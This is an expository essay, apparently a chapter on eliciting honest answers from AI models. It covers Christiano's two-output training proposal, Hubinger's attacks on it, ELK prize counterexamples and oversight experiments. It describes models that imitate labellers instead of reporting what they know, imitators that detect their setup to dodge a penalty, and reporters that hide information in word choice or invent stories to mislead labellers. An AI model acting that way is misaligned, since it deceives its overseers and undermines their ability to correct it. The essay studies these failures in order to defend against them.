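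Ordinary training reduces prediction error, often with a penalty on large weights, but never computes a description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a small weight can still carry a lot of information if it is stored precisely enough. Christiano answers this kind of objection by treating training as if it penalised the squared distance between the final weights and the initial ones. Up to a constant, this penalty is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights, so it can be expressed in bits. But it doesn't measure how long a rule is in words. A network may need many changes to its weights to implement a short rule such as "say no when the view is blocked".

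Networks seem to favour simple functions in some sense. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises evidence that common architectures and ways of setting the initial weights make simple functions far more likely than complex ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes this preference as present even before training, though its role varies with the kind of image task.

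A philosophical objection is that "simple" has no fixed meaning. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues gave a small network random weights and found a bias towards logical functions with short descriptions. According to the objection, any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so any learner can be said to prefer simplicity. We can't use that claim to make predictions until we specify which measure the learner uses. Under one measure, a model that imitates the cheap labels might take 1,000 bits to describe and the intended model 10,000, but another measure might reverse the order.

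One way to measure a model's description length is prequential coding, in which a sender transmits the labels in order and predicts each one with a model trained on all the earlier ones. Early predictions are poor, so the early labels take more bits to send than they would with the final model. The total excess estimates the final model's description length. If the excess is half a bit per label for the first 2,000 labels and zero after that, the estimate is 1,000 bits. By this measure, a model is short if the network learns it from few examples. The claim that imitation is shorter than honesty then means that networks learn imitation from fewer examples, which developers could test wherever they know the right answers.

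Marty and colleagues used this measure to predict when a network would change from one rule to another. Their network had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In a second version, small watermarks at the edge of the picture were a better clue than the digit's shape, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The researchers estimated the length of each rule separately and calculated the amount of data at which one rule's total would fall below the other's.

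With little data the network relied on colour, and with more it switched to shape, much as a learner would abandon the simpler imitating model once enough corrections counted against it. In the watermark version, the network relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermarks. Uncorrected errors have a similar effect, because a larger dataset eventually favours a model that exploits them. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations tested. But the networks changed gradually and passed through mixtures of two rules, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. A real network might likewise become partly an imitator and partly honest. The experiment also compared visual clues in a small artificial task, which is quite different from comparing honesty with imitation.

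*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found correlations above 0.9 between the same extra bits and a network's generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. It also notes that researchers still debate whether a preference for simplicity explains how very large networks generalise. The result concerns new pictures from the same source as the training data, where the imitator and the intended model agree.

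These results support using the scoring rule to predict the direction of an effect, for instance that more varied corrections should weaken a learned exception. They don't support any particular number of bits, especially for a model that has already learned a great deal. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to learn, because the model has absorbed much of the necessary structure before it sees any labels. Mallen and Belrose reported, with reservations, that GPT-4o-mini scored 92% on MMLU after it was given ten correct answers. This fits the suggestion, because ten answers to four-way multiple-choice questions carry at most 20 bits, so the model must have been close to answering that way already. We can't tell from the score whether the model reports what it represents or predicts what an examiner would mark as correct, because on most exam questions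 the two are the same.

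## Learning two answers at once so that imitation loses its advantage

However many corrections the developers add, the intended model stays 8,000 bits behind the expensive imitator. In May 2021, Christiano proposed closing that gap by changing what the learner treats as simple. The intended model in effect describes language twice, once in its rules for putting its own representation into words and once in its model of people, who speak the language. Christiano wants the learner to specify language first and then work out much of what people are like from it, so that it describes language only once.

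### Two outputs that must agree

The learner trains one model with two outputs, which share a world model and both answer every question. The developers will use the *main output*, and the *second output* serves only to shape the training. Christiano hopes that the main output will put the world model's contents into words, as the intended model does, while the second output predicts what the viewer would say.

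He defines the learner's preferences by an imaginary random procedure:

1. Draw both outputs and about half of the world model at random, with short descriptions more likely than long ones. This half contains nothing about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including the people. If the two outputs disagree on a chosen set of questions, discard this half and draw again until they agree.

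Training then looks for the draw that most probably produced the labels.

If only one in 1,024 possible second halves makes the outputs agree, redrawing discards the others and makes that one 1,024 times as probable, which has the same effect as shortening its description by 10 bits. Suppose the clips show ten kinds of scene, the intended output needs 10 bits to specify which of them call for "yes", and the viewer in the world model is equally likely to answer in any of the 1,024 possible ways. Only one such viewer matches the intended output on all ten kinds, so requiring agreement offsets the 10 bits. Two outputs that both imitate the viewer would agree whichever viewer the procedure drew, so redrawing would not make them any more probable.

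Christiano applies the same reasoning to language as a whole. Most possible models of people describe speakers who would answer the questions wrongly or make no sense. He supposes that a randomly drawn model of people is as unlikely to use language correctly as a randomly drawn intended output, with a probability of 2^(−10,000) in each case. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits, and with N for the trillion bits of the world model, the total is

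(N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

A model that simply imitates the cheap labels is equally complex. Christiano doubts that the agreement requirement can improve on this tie, because the second stage could always satisfy it by making one output a copy of the other. This limits how improbable agreement can be, and therefore how much complexity the requirement can offset.

A learner with an ordinary preference for short descriptions could in principle make the same saving by storing only the first half and searching for a matching second half for each question. But that search would make the model far too slow to use. Christiano's algorithm searches during training instead.

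For a neural network, let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ₁ the weights after the first stage and θ₂ the final weights. Training maximises

L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−|θ − θ₁|² − λC(θ)) dθ.

L measures how well the main output fits the labels, C is the average disagreement between the outputs, and λ is a large constant. The squared distances stand for description length. The last term is the saving. Its integral runs over all possible final weights and is small when few weights near θ₁ make the outputs agree. Subtracting the logarithm of the integral then raises the score.

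Computing that integral exactly would require a new optimisation for every candidate θ₁. Christiano hoped to avoid this by alternating updates to θ₁ and θ₂, as in generative adversarial networks, where two networks learn by competing. But he told a commenter that he did not particularly expect this version of the formula to work.

### The small and large datasets

Christiano uses two datasets to break the tie in favour of honest answers. The *small dataset* contains questions on which the cheap and expensive processes give the same answer and the developers believe that answer. The *large dataset* contains all of these plus corrections, perhaps one for every ten examples in the small dataset. The two outputs have to agree on the small dataset, but only the main output has to fit the large one. The corrections may include hypothetical cases, such as staged clips in which an actor removes the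 object behind a screen. The panel has confirmed roughly 2,000 of the viewer's labels for the 100,000 clips, so about 200 corrections would be enough, and the developers have 1,900.

For each output, the learner could learn the intended model, an imitator of the cheap labelling process or an imitator of the expensive one, which makes nine possible pairs. If it learns the same model for both outputs, it has to describe that model only once.

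| Main output | Second output | Bits to describe the outputs | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Cheap imitator | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Expensive imitator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Expensive imitator | Cheap imitator | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000, by assumption | at least N + 1,000 |
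| Expensive imitator | Expensive imitator | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Expensive imitator | Intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Cheap imitator | Any of the three | – | – | does not fit the corrections |

The pair that Christiano hopes for has the lowest total. Agreement offsets the bits needed to specify the intended output, whichever imitator accompanies it. The total therefore depends only on the length of the imitator, and the learner selects the pair with the shorter one. Its total is 1,000 bits lower than those of the nearest alternatives because the two imitators differ in length by that amount.

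This method also needs fewer corrections. When the learner simply preferred short descriptions, it took more than 900 corrections for the intended model to overtake the one that imitates the cheap labelling process. Here the two start with equal totals. At 10 bits per correction, 200 corrections raise the total for two imitators of the cheap process to N + 3,000 bits.

Christiano warns that pairs outside these nine might do better, and the imitator with a learned exception is an obvious candidate. Suppose the main output predicts the viewer but answers "no" when something blocks the view, while the second output predicts the viewer without that exception. By the earlier figures, the pair takes 1,300 bits to describe. The small dataset contains no screen clips, so the outputs agree on it whatever the viewer is like, and the total is N + 1,300. That is only 300 bits more than the total for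 the pair Christiano hopes for. If agreement saved 9,500 bits instead of 10,000, the imitator pair would have the lower total. More varied corrections would increase the lead of the pair Christiano hopes for.

### What the result depends on

Christiano calls his assumptions "somewhat-heroic". The result depends most on the expensive process being harder to imitate than the cheap one. If the expensive imitator took only 900 bits, a pair of expensive imitators would take N + 900 bits, the same as the intended output paired with an expensive imitator. Both pairs fit every correction, so neither length nor fit would favour the honest pair.

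A process can be expensive to run and still be short to describe. The panel costs 50 times as much per clip as the viewer, but "check the other cameras and the logs, then answer" may add very little to a description of how people answer questions. Christiano relies on AI assistance to make the expensive process more complicated to predict. A model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself, so to predict an answer that people reached with the help of such models, it would need a more roundabout method, such as working out where a game between several similar models would settle. He told a commenter that this assistance was probably the most important difference between the two processes, and that if so, the cheap process might as well use all the same cameras and logs. His main worry is that predicting even the cheap process efficiently might take equally complicated methods,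 which would remove the difference in complexity.

The small dataset also has to be rich enough to determine correct language use, or agreement won't save the full 10,000 bits. If it saved only 8,500, the honest pair would need N + 2,500 bits, more than a pair of expensive imitators. The clips would fall far short of this condition because every question is whether one object is in one room, and agreement on those answers implies very little about how people use language in general. Developers would need reliable answers to questions on a wide range of subjects.

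The agreement between the cheap and expensive imitators, by contrast, must not save many bits. If it saved 1,500, that pair could take as few as N + 500 bits, and the developers would use an output that imitates the panel. Christiano expected little saving because the expensive process would usually defer to the cheap one, so a model of one would nearly determine the other. He called this assumption possibly "dicey". When a commenter asked how the deferring would work, he withdrew the word "defer" and said he mostly imagined the expensive process labelling independently, with an example entering the small dataset only if the two labels matched. The assumption then needs a different justification, presumably that the viewer and the panel speak the same language and a model of one supplies most of a model of the other.

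The commenter also assumed the labels need only be equivalent as judged by the expensive process. Christiano replied that they probably have to be exactly equal. If the viewer's label differs slightly from the correct one and the developers let it pass, the imitator predicts the difference and the intended output misses it. Exact equality is easy for yes-or-no answers. For longer ones, he would have labellers compare two answers and give a verdict only when confident.

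Finally, the intended output has to fit both datasets. An error that both labelling processes make in the large dataset counts against the intended output, but not against an imitator of the expensive process. At 10 bits each, 100 predictable shared errors would cancel the intended output's 1,000-bit lead.

Christiano presented this as work in progress, with no working code, and thought almost all of the specifics were relatively unlikely to hold up in the long term. He planned to look next for ways the approach could fail.

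### Attacks on the levelling step

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the idea with Christiano, published a list of such failures two months later. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021), a defender proposes a preference among models that lets honest answers do at least as well as imitation, and an attacker looks for an imitator that does better. Hubinger leaves out the corrections and asks only whether the agreement requirement produces a tie.

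Hubinger first considers whether honest answers need this help. A world model that includes people must contain a great deal of information about language, and an honest output might reuse it. He finds this very plausible, but describes two cases in which it would not work. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, the rules of language may be hard to extract from it. If it represents people's reasoning at a higher level, their errors may be mixed in with the rules, and an output that reused the rules would repeat the errors.

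His analysis can be put in terms of two quantities. Let c(H) be the length of the correct model of people, and let S be the length of the shortest model of people that makes the two outputs agree. Agreement saves at most S bits, so the learner pays at least

c(H) − S

for its model of people. To produce a tie, S has to be about as large as the 10,000 bits that the intended output costs.

The difficulty is that the first stage can impose any condition on the second, as long as it describes that condition. One such condition is that an honest output and an imitator agree, but an imitator can impose a different condition and save description length too.

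**Bit-splitting.** The argument for a tie puts the model of people in the second stage and nearly everything else in the first. Christiano's formula discourages that division because it squares the distance each weight moves. Moving a weight a distance d in one stage adds d² to the penalty, whereas moving it half that distance in each stage adds d²/4 + d²/4 = d²/2. Training therefore favours spreading everything over both stages. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but he points out that this advantage depends on the squaring. If the penalty were proportional to distance, it would be d for both divisions. He suggests using networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size.

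An imitator can put its whole world model in the second stage and require it to be logically consistent, which saves many bits by excluding all the self-contradictory world models. The honest model can require both consistency and agreement, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency already determines 4,000 bits of how people use language, agreement can save only another 6,000. The intended output still takes 10,000 bits to describe, because the learner describes it in the first stage, before either condition applies. The honest model therefore needs 4,000 more bits than the imitator. Hubinger proposes applying the conditions in several rounds, with consistency first, so that a later description of the intended output would also benefit from it. He had not worked this out in full and was unsure that it would solve the problem.

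**Dataset conditioning.** In Christiano's version the outputs have to agree on the training questions, so the procedure uses the training data before it has begun to fit them. An imitator can exploit this by requiring its world model to predict one part of each training input from another, such as the second half of each clip from the first. Only a very good world model can do that, so this requirement may determine most of the world model, including how people talk. Requiring agreement would then save almost nothing more. Hubinger thinks this is probably the most damaging attack on the original proposal.

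His patch is to check the condition on every possible input instead of on the training data. The attacker would then have to specify which inputs are real, which may take about as many bits as the world model. Hubinger found a shortcut that works if some documents in the training data carry a cryptographic signature, which is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge. The imitator could require good predictions for signed documents only, and if people wrote them, predicting them requires much of what there is to know about language. Developers could block the shortcut by hiding the training data from the program that searches for violations of the condition, but it is hard to see how they would train such a program.

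**Rocks for brains.** Checking every possible input creates another problem. It includes inputs that would fool people, such as a clip with falsified logs, and there an honest output should disagree with an imitator. Hubinger therefore requires agreement only where a person would understand the situation. But whether a person would understand depends on the model of people, which the learner draws in the second stage. The shortest model that meets the condition describes people who understand nothing, as if they had rocks for brains, since the outputs then never have to agree. If that model takes 50 bits, S falls from 10,000 to 50 and the honest pair costs at least

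N + 11,000 − 50 = N + 10,950.

This happens even if the learner doesn't choose these people. Because they would pass, passing is no longer improbable, so the correct model of people gets almost no saving for it. Hubinger considers this essentially fatal to the patched version. A possible solution is to require agreement on a set of basic factual questions that developers can define without referring to a model of people. He doesn't think defining such a set would be very difficult, but he doesn't give a definition.

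Another attack leaves both outputs as intended but changes the modelled people. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, the learner doesn't have to describe what they would do at that age. No training example contradicts this, so the learner ends up with a shorter but incorrect model of people. Christiano had anticipated something similar and proposed holding the intended output fixed while training adjusts the model to make the outputs agree, so that simplifying the world would have no benefit. Hubinger converted this into a random procedure that he could analyse and found that it gave the intended model an advantage of only a factor of two, which might not be enough. The procedure also includes a step that draws models uniformly at random, which is probably impossible with neural networks.

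None of these problems had a complete solution when Hubinger published. He expected defining "a person would understand this" to be the easiest, because the idea seemed intuitively simple even though he could not write it down. A commenter on his post raised a more general difficulty. "How many chairs are in this room?" has one honest answer, but "How should I design a chair?" has many, and choosing the one a person would find most useful comes close to predicting a person. Christiano replied that developers could settle such choices separately, for example by having models debate which answer is better and using the main output only for factual questions. He added that other problems were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail first.

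### Penalties on imitation

In December 2021 the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) programme took over this line of work. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came from a week's work with Christiano on the earlier approach, now has a note saying that the ELK report made it obsolete. Christiano and colleagues divide the model into a *predictor*, which forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. The reporter can answer honestly or imitate people, much as an output could in the earlier proposal. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a plausible case in which it produces an imitator. Hubinger had worked in a similar way.

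The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, offered prizes for new methods. In its announcement, ARC said that for every method it had thought of, it could describe a case where the trained model would give clearly wrong answers to simple questions despite having the information to answer correctly. It left open whether such cases would arise in practice. *ELK prize results* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes totalling $274,000. A proposal could win by withstanding the counterexamples already listed, and the results describe new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

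The ELK programme's most similar proposal to the two-output method penalises reporters that would work with many different predictors. An imitator needs only the predicted video and a model of what people would conclude from it, so it would give the same answers with any predictor that forecast the same video. An honest reporter has to translate one particular predictor's internal state, so its answers would be nonsense with another predictor. The penalty should therefore mainly affect imitators, just as the agreement requirement was meant to produce a saving only for a pair of outputs that includes an honest one.

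The counterexample is an imitator that first tests whether it is connected to the predictor it was trained with. If so, it predicts what people would say, and if not, it answers at random. This imitator works with only one predictor, so it escapes the penalty, and if the test is short, it can still be much simpler than an honest reporter. In Hubinger's attacks, an imitator similarly adds a condition of its own and receives a reward meant for honesty.

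Two entrants proposed extending the penalty to any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. Removing the test from the imitator would be one such conversion. The Alignment Research Center responded with an imitator whose code is so scrambled that finding and removing the test would be as hard as learning to imitate people from scratch.

One of the prize-winning ideas is that training could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. This suits the screen clips unusually well. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a film of the untouched room in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames and nobody watching the video could notice it. An honest reporter would give nearly the same answer before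 and after that point, since the events in the room have hardly changed, but an imitator would switch abruptly from "gone" to "still there". The method fails if the predictor stores information in something like sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change the internal state but could reverse the facts it describes, and an honest reporter would then incur the penalty too.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with another task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should contain useful information, but a dishonest reporter could pass hidden information to the second system through its choice of words. If developers restricted the wording, the reporter could still encode the information in false statements about things people can't check, including whether anyone has tampered with the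 camera.

Some entrants tried to get past imitation by training the model on increasingly careful judgements from many expensive processes, hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. According to the Alignment Research Center, the model might instead learn to predict a labeller somewhat more careful than any in the series. If that labeller would still miss some kinds of tampering, so would the model.

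The prize results also cast doubt on the assumption the 2021 proposal most depended on, which was Christiano's expectation that an expensive process with AI assistance would be hard to imitate. According to the results, a model of people who are assisted by AI, and who train further AI systems to assist them, might be too slow or too complex for training to favour, but a new argument is needed to show that it is, and that the complexity would matter for predicting the training data.

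Nobody appears to have published an implementation or experimental test of the two-output algorithm. In general terms, the algorithm is supposed to find the two simplest rules that fit the data and differ in a meaningful way. Researchers could first test this without a model of people, by checking whether the algorithm finds two different ways of recognising a dog in a photograph and whether a few corrected labels determine which one the main output uses.

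## How reliable the expensive process has to be

So far, the panel has been right about every clip it checked. A real panel makes mistakes, and when the cheap labels are mostly right, even a few mistakes can make a large share of its corrections wrong. Suppose the panel answers wrongly on a random 1% of clips. If it checks all 100,000, it fixes 1,980 of the viewer's 2,000 errors but also overturns 980 labels that were right. About a third of its corrections are wrong, even though it makes only half as many mistakes as the viewer.

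Replacing the labels still lowers the total number of errors, as it does whenever the panel is right in more than half of the disagreements. A difference classifier reduces the harm from the panel's mistakes. Of the 3,000 clips it flags, 1,900 have wrong labels and 1,100 have right ones, so the same panel would correct 1,881 labels and introduce 11 errors.

However, high average accuracy may not be enough if the panel's errors follow a pattern. A learner can fit those errors as easily as it fitted the viewer's, and each one counts against the intended model by about 10 bits.

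### Time, numbers and specialist knowledge

The simplest way to improve a judgement is to spend longer on it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of some 5,000 words were right 48.6% of the time. The published accuracy for teams with no time limit is 93.5%. The two figures come from different readers, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the extra time helps.

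Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's assistant. Individual workers matched careful reference labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six workers matched them 80.6% of the time. If five judges of that individual accuracy made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, so the workers must often have been wrong about the same sentences. Another judge helps most when they have evidence or knowledge that the others lack.

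Specialists have such knowledge, as the retina specialists did when they found early signs of disease that ordinary graders had missed. But some questions range over more fields than any one specialist knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out an answer in their own field. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart is not the cause. The paper calls this a complementary label and derives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy from such labels. Suppose there are K possible answers and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. A model's wrong answer then matches the excluded one with probability 1/(K − 1), so

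error rate = (K − 1) × (share of cases in which the model gives the excluded answer).

If there are ten possible diagnoses and each label rules out one of the nine wrong ones at random, a model that gives the ruled-out diagnosis in 2% of cases is wrong in about 18% (nine times 2%). Multiplying by nine also magnifies sampling noise, so developers need more of these labels than of ordinary ones.

### Help from AI models

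A model can also flag problems for people to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labellers listed the flaws in short summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms written by a language model. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

The assisted labellers might simply have accepted false criticisms. To check, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted labellers found it 27% of the time. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted group. Assisted labellers therefore found more real flaws with about the same share of invalid criticisms, but they still missed more than half of the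 hidden flaws.

OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the critic caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, even though they spent about 50 minutes on each example. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

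The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to have found a problem, another person read the criticism and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the critic chose which answers were reviewed in the first group, acting as a difference classifier as well as an assistant. Nobody measured how many of those same answers people would have marked down without its criticisms.

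### When help misleads the judges

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot that helped them was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot, still below the chatbot's own 75%.

The chatbot's help did the most damage on the questions it had got wrong, where the judges were most needed. They answered only 72 of these 192 questions correctly, when tossing a coin would have got about 96 right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. People who first read its arguments for both answers did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people researched a model's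 answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The first study used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but people would probably find them harder to catch.

Jain and colleagues used an AI rater that labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. They kept its labels where it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time, so using the people's labels there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

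They then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. In that version, people saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Also showing them the reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. With majority votes from people who saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted workers took part later and could have done the task before.

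In a further round with more practised workers, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Developers therefore can't assume that a form of help that works at first will keep working. The published figures also imply that about 125 of the best system's 167 remaining errors were in sentences that the AI had labelled confidently and nobody had checked.

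### Testing whether the expensive process is better

One way to test an expensive process is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed in 2021. Developers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the results. If the non-experts' procedure does well, developers have some reason to trust it on tasks that nobody can score.

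Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. The non-experts talked to an Anthropic chatbot and then answered either questions from MMLU or questions about the stories with the five-minute limit.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
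| Weighted majority of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but worse than the experts. The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth participant from each task for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which developers could not provide for a task with no known answers.

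Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy can score higher than either people or the model alone, even if nobody detects any of the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models come to know more of what people know. A better test of an AI-assisted panel is whether it does better than always accepting the model's answer, particularly on questions the model gets wrong.

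Developers can also have a third process audit the expensive one. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a project with Anthropic, collected about 200,000 examples of language models lying or telling the truth. The original labels came from automatic signals. For sycophancy, the signal was whether a model changed its answer after a hint about the user's opinion. But a hint can also change an answer at random, and this signal counted those changes as sycophancy.

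A GPT-5 judge with complete ground-truth information then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be the model's own, the judge changed 46%.

To check whether GPT-5 was reliable enough for this role, the researchers compared its verdicts with one person's on five to ten examples from each of seven categories. The two agreed on 53 of 65 examples, or about 82%, so some of the changed labels may be new mistakes. A majority vote of five AI judges never agreed with the person more often than GPT-5 did alone. The samples were small, and eight agreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The comparison also left out self-sycophancy, the category with the 46% figure. The researchers say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

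### Errors that both processes make

Comparing two processes does not reveal the errors they share. Suppose the viewer is wrong about 2,000 of the 100,000 clips and the panel is wrong about 1,000. The table shows the result in two cases, one where their errors are independent and one where the panel is wrong only on clips the viewer also gets wrong.

| Clips | Independent errors | Shared errors |
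|---|---|---|
| Both right | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Only the viewer wrong | 1,980 | 1,000 |
| Only the panel wrong | 980 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 1,000 |
| **Disagreements** | **2,960** | **1,000** |

For a yes-or-no question, the disagreement rate is

a + b − 2s,

where a and b are the two error rates and s is the share of inputs on which both are wrong. The viewer's true error rate is 2% in both columns, but an audit would put it at nearly 3% if the errors were independent and at 1% if they were shared. The shared case also looks better in another way, because every correction in it is right.

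AI assistance can make shared errors more likely. If a language model supplies the cheap labels and a related model advises the panel, both processes may rely on the same false assumption. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels may harm training.

To find shared errors, a third process has to check clips on which the viewer and the panel agree, as the specialists did with 5% of the agreements in the Thai eye-screening study. If it checks 3,000 of these clips at random and finds no errors, the developers can be 95% confident that the collection contains fewer than about 100 shared errors. Even 100 would cancel a 1,000-bit lead. This check would cost more than the main audit, and the third process may make systematic errors of its own.

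### The hidden chair

In his 2021 proposal, Christiano accepts that developers will never remove every shared error and aims for labels that aren't wrong in any way the model can identify. In his example, someone glances around a room, counts the chairs and misses one that is hidden from view. Other people later study the video carefully and miss it too, so the wrong count stays in the training data.

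Suppose there are five chairs and the label is "four". The effect on training depends on what the model can work out.

| What the model can tell | Honest answer | Imitator's answer | Which answer the label penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hidden chair | four | four | neither |
| The chair is there, but not that people will miss it | five | five | both |
| The chair is there and people will miss it | five | four | only the honest one |

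Training on the label favours imitation only in the last row, where the model has learned about the chair and why people overlook it. The expensive process therefore only needs to avoid mistakes that the model can both recognise and predict. This is easier than avoiding every mistake while the model is weak, but it gets harder as the model learns more about the world and its labellers.

Shared errors also do less damage if labellers follow Christiano's rule of judging between two answers only when they are confident. Under this rule, a mistake favours imitation only if the honest answer was good and the labellers were confident that it was worse. If they are unsure which answer is better, they skip the question and do no harm.

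The method depends on people being right when they feel confident. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, the combined vote reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of those. Keeping only the confident answers would have left about 16 of the 22 errors on MMLU and about 11 of the 14 on the story questions. Participants weren't told to abstain when unsure, and they chose among four options instead of comparing two answers, so stricter instructions might work better.

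Christiano hopes that the model can make people doubt a label when they are confident and wrong. If the model has learned why people missed the chair, it should be able to explain the mistake, perhaps by pointing out a chair leg visible in a mirror. The labellers only need to find the explanation plausible enough to skip the question, even if it doesn't convince them that there are five chairs.

Models may not always be able to give such explanations. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could detect flaws in answers without describing them, and saw no clear sign that larger models were closing this gap. Their models date from 2022, so the gap may be different today.

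Christiano himself raises a more serious objection, that a model may learn to invent elaborate stories about how people are wrong. If labellers skip every question for which it has a plausible story, some of its real errors can go uncorrected. Christiano replies that training would neither penalise nor favour such a model. If the earlier parts of his proposal worked, the learner would already favour an honest model, as long as the remaining questions were varied enough that inventing stories would not save many bits. His reply therefore depends on the untested two-output method. He also suggests simple precautions, such as not collecting training data where a strong adversary is trying to mislead people.

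### What an ideal person could conclude

Even with perfect labellers, corrections have an upper limit, which Christiano described in a follow-up post about differences between how people and models represent the world. Let ω be the available evidence, such as the recordings and logs, and let s be a possible course of events described in people's terms. O(s) is the evidence that s would produce. An ideal person with unlimited time to think would answer questions using

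P(s | O(s) = ω),

the probability of each course of events given the evidence. The intended model does the same calculation with its own representation, s′, and then uses a translation c to put the result into people's terms:

c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)).

Better labelling can remove errors caused by carelessness, haste and faulty reasoning, bringing the labels closer to what the ideal person would say. But if a thief falsifies every camera and log well enough, even the ideal person will conclude that the object is still in the room. The model might detect the forgery from details that mean nothing to people. A learner could fit all the corrected labels by imitating the ideal person, and would then report that the object was there. As in the Game of Life example, that imitation may also take fewer bits to specify than honest reporting. Christiano did not think his two-output method, as it stood,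 would handle this case.

Extra sensors would give the ideal person more evidence, and AI systems could help design them. Christiano was unsure how far this could go, and he found it strange that developers should have to build physical sensors to extract information their model already had.

There are other facts that no correction can supply, because people have no concepts for them. Suppose a model represents the bacteria in Alice's lungs but people have never heard of bacteria. The translation into human concepts leaves the bacteria out, and no labeller could ask about them or recognise a correct answer. An honest model could still report that Alice will fall ill. Christiano tentatively concludes that answers like this would be enough, because events people can't understand are only a problem if they have consequences people can understand.

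## Experiments on whether models learn the truth or the labeller

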